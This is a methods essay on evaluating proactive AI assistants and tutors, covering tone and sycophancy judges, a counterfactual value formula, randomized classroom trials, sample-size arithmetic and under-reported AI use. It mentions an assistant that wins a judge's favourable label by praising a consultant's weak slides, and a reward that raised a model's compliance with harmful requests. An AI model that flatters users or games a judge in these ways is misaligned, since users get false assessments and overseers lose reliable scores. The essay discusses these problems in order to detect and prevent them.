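*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort replies into six tones, including condescending and patronizing ("Let me explain this in the simplest possible way"). The model's labels matched those of a human rater, who was one of the researchers, for 92 percent of one set of 50 replies but only 64 percent of another. The model also labels only the dominant tone of a reply, so "You seem to be stuck. Would you like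 three outlines?" would probably pass as neutral and professional.

This judge doesn't check whether a reply is correct, and its most favorable label covers "validating" replies, so an assistant could earn that label by telling the consultant that her weak slides are excellent. Judges that detect flattery can make the opposite mistake and penalize accurate agreement. The instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) count a reply as sycophantic if it "agrees with, validates, or adopts the user's premise". If the consultant complains that renewal data is hard to summarize, and it is, an assistant that agrees gets the same label as one that flatters her. ELEPHANT has a similar weakness with receptive replies.

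Developers can check a judge of flattery with four messages about the same slides. Two correctly call the ending weak, one bluntly and one tactfully. The other two wrongly call it strong, again one bluntly and one tactfully. The judge should separate the true messages from the false ones, regardless of tact.

Scores for following general rules can also be poor training targets. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for following each section of a set of written principles, and its score for carrying out harmful requests rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When they combined this reward with checklists written for each task, the score fell to 14.9. For an offer about the consultant's chart, a checklist could cover whether the message mentions the old figures, avoids commenting on her ability and proposes only the correction.

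SIGMA's tasks also come in pairs that differ in one important fact, which would be a good format for testing offers of help. For example, a chart could use last year's figures in one version and this year's in the other, and the assistant should speak up only about the first.

### Why accuracy and acceptance aren't enough

An assistant could pass all these tests and still do people no good. In the September 2026 survey *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang and colleagues argue that neither accurate timing nor a high acceptance rate shows what offers are worth. To know that, we have to compare people's results with what would have happened without the offers:

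value = (Y₁ − Y₀) − λ(C₁ − C₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the average results with and without offers, such as test scores. C₁ and C₀ are the corresponding burdens, such as minutes lost to interruptions. λ is how much of the result we would give up to avoid one unit of burden. Developers should choose λ before they see the data, because otherwise they can pick a value that makes their product look good.

Accurately targeted offers of help can still do harm. In an invented example, 30 of 100 students are about to get a problem wrong. A tutor offers help to 27 of them and to 9 others, for a precision of 75 percent, a recall of 90 percent and an F1 of 0.82. But its explanation is so poor that only 3 of the 27 go on to get the problem right, and it confuses 4 of the 9 who would have succeeded alone into getting it wrong. As a result, 31 students fail instead of 30.

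A company can also raise its acceptance rate just by making "yes" the easiest button to press. Tang and colleagues compared 13 test sets and studies of proactive assistants and found only two that measured outcomes for people. One observed 12 people for about an hour. The other covered 1,508 students for a semester, but their sessions were anonymous, so nobody could follow an individual over time.

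### A trial with students

Suppose a school wants to know how its AI tutor should offer help with areas. The software treats every wrong answer as a moment of need and gives each student one of three versions, chosen at random:

- a help button and no message
- the button and "You seem to be stuck. Do you want to see a drawing?"
- the button and "Areas and perimeters are easy to mix up. Do you want to see a drawing?"

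The drawing is the same in all three versions. Comparing the two messages shows the effect of the wording, and comparing either message with the button alone shows whether an offer helps. Each student should see the same version throughout, because students who see both messages may notice the difference and guess what the trial is about.

Timing is easier to vary within the same student. After each mistake, the software could randomly either offer the drawing at once or wait for a second failed attempt. Researchers call this a micro-randomized trial, and Tang and colleagues recommend it where it is safe and ethical. Withholding an offer from somebody in a medical emergency wouldn't be acceptable.

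A wrong answer is an imperfect sign that a student needs help, since some mistakes are typos. But it has the same meaning in all three groups and doesn't depend on whether the student asks for help. In an office, the equivalent could be a broken formula or a failed software test.

The fairest comparison uses each student's first mistake. If one message teaches more students how areas work, those students will stop making mistakes, and later mistakes in that group will come mostly from students who are still struggling. Uptake could then differ between the groups because the students differ, even if the wording no longer matters.

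The school should record five outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake given need | Share of mistakes after which the student uses the drawing | Students may accept help from an offer that insults them |
| Self-threat | A short question after a few randomly chosen mistakes | Flattery lowers it |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in solving a similar problem alone | It can rise without any gain in skill |
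| Later performance | A test without the tutor a week later | Students may learn but come to dislike asking for help |
| Behavior after a refusal | Later requests, reactions to the next offer, switching offers off | Few students refuse if refusing is difficult |

These outcomes can easily move in opposite directions. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, for example, uptake and later performance would have conflicted. Self-efficacy and performance can conflict too. A student who learns why her answers were wrong may feel less confident, even though she is more likely to get the next one right.

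Behavior after a refusal may reveal harm that the other measures miss. Suppose the "stuck" message gets more students to open the drawing today, but those who decline never press the help button again. Uptake would be high in the first week and fall later. The school also has to keep counting students who switch the tutor off, because otherwise the figures will include only students satisfied enough to keep it.

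The school could ask all three groups how good they feel they are at this kind of problem. This question avoids suggesting to students that they should feel stupid, and it also makes sense to students who saw no message. If the school asks it after only one mistake in ten, it can check whether the question itself changes what students do next.

### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide opposite effects in different groups. If a school's message raises uptake by 10 points among beginners and lowers it by 10 points among equally many skilled students, average uptake doesn't change, but the school should send the message only to beginners.

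Prior skill is worth checking because skilled people may find an offer more insulting and gain less from it. The school has to measure it before the trial, since the tutor may change it. Gender is worth checking because experiments disagree on whether women who use AI face a larger penalty. Visibility matters because people may accept help in private that they refuse when a classmate can see the screen. Almog varied visibility at random among freelancers, and the school could do the same by giving randomly chosen students a privacy filter for their screens.

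Five outcomes and three ways to divide the students give the school 15 comparisons. Even if the messages made no difference to anyone, there would be about a 54 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5 percent level, assuming the comparisons were independent. The school should therefore name its main comparison in advance and treat surprising results in the others as ideas to test in the next trial.

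### How many people a trial needs

In the Tennessee schools, the median student wrote to Khanmigo in 17 percent of the sessions with a mistake. Suppose a better message would raise uptake from 17 to 22 percent. The school wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase (the trial's power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the message makes no difference. Each group then needs

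n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.17 and p₂ is 0.22. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power. This gives 7.84 × 0.3127 / 0.0025, or about 980 students per group.

Detecting a smaller effect requires far more students. To detect an increase from 17 to 19 percent, each group would need about 5,800. That could be the more realistic target, because the experiments with postcards and emails suggest that wording alone often changes behavior very little. A trial also needs more students to test whether a message works differently for two subgroups. If the subgroups are equally large, detecting a 5-point difference between their effects takes about four times as many students as detecting an average effect of 5 points.

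The formula also assumes each observation is independent. The school can't reach 980 by recording 20 mistakes from each of 49 students, because a student who ignored the tutor yesterday will probably ignore it today. Students in Tennessee differed widely in how often they wrote to the tutor. Chatbot use in *ProAgentBench* came in bursts with long gaps, so we learn less from two moments in the same afternoon than from two moments from different people.

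To correct for this, researchers multiply the sample by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations from each student, and ρ measures how similar those observations are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 mistakes per student and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so each group needs about 6,570 mistakes, or about 330 students. Recording more mistakes per student reduces the number of students needed, but with this ρ, each group would still need almost 300 students even if each of them made thousands of mistakes.

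Classrooms cause the same problem when a school gives everyone in a class the same message, because the 25 students share a teacher, a timetable and a view of each other's screens. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and each group needs about 3,330 students, or 134 classrooms. Assigning messages to individual students would require fewer students, but neighbors could then compare messages. Both values of ρ are invented, and a school should estimate its own from earlier records.

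### What people admit and what they do

Asking people how much they use AI is easier than recording it, but many don't answer accurately. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the students estimated that 90 percent of their peers did. The researchers conclude that students hide their own use to look better, which is called social desirability bias. In a second survey, of 98 undergraduates, some said that admitting to AI use meant admitting you were lazy or couldn't do the work alone.

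The gap may exaggerate the problem. According to The Hechinger Report, students may also overestimate how many of their peers use AI, as they often overestimate how many drink heavily. It describes the 90 percent as the share who believed that "the average student" uses AI. If that was the question, the two figures don't measure the same thing, because on a campus where 60 percent of students use AI, everyone could correctly say that the average student does.

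In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) avoided this problem with a list experiment among Vietnamese undergraduates. One group sees a list of harmless activities and says only how many apply to them. Another group does the same with a list that also includes cheating with AI. If the averages are, say, 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent of students have cheated, though nobody has had to admit it. They found almost three times as much cheating this way as when they asked directly. The method needs large samples because the answers to the harmless items vary too.

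Under-reporting can also distort a comparison between two messages. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) warns that social desirability bias can distort the effects measured in experiments. A message that describes AI help as normal might make people more willing to admit using it without making them use it more. If the school relied on a questionnaire, it would mistake more honest answers for greater use.

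Software logs solve that problem, but they don't record students' use of other AI tools on their own phones. In a survey for *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 AI users said they had used it secretly. A trial should therefore count use in the logs and add a list experiment about other tools. Otherwise, a more tactful message could appear to increase AI use when students had only switched from a private chatbot to the school's tutor.

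Vignettes, which ask people to imagine a situation, have a related weakness because they record only what people expect to do. On Koko, people's expectations weren't a very good guide to what they later did. The school can still use vignettes to cheaply narrow twenty possible messages to two or three, then test those with real offers.

A new message can look better than it is because it is novel. To measure this effect, the school could start some students' offers six weeks late. Suppose that in week seven, students who have just started receiving offers accept 25 percent of them, while students who have received them from the beginning accept 18 percent. Both groups are measured in the same week, so the 7-point difference is probably due to having seen many offers. Comparing week one with week seven would mix this effect with the effects of harder lessons or approaching exams.

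### A minimum set of measures

A developer could report the following for each kind of offer:

- how it defines need, how often need arises, and how many unneeded offers people receive per hour
- uptake given need, counted per person and per moment, compared with people who have only a button
- self-threat and self-efficacy, from short questions to a random sample of users in every group
- how well people later do the same kind of task without help
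- what people do after a refusal, including how many turn the offers off
- the number of people, the length of the trial, and the results by prior skill, gender and visibility of the screen

The developer can get most of the figures on need, uptake and refusals from its logs. Any breakdown by gender will be incomplete, because users should be free not to state theirs. Later performance is the most expensive to measure, since it requires setting a comparable task and persuading people to do it without help. A company that can't afford to test every user could test a few hundred, as long as it also tests a randomly chosen group that never received the offers.
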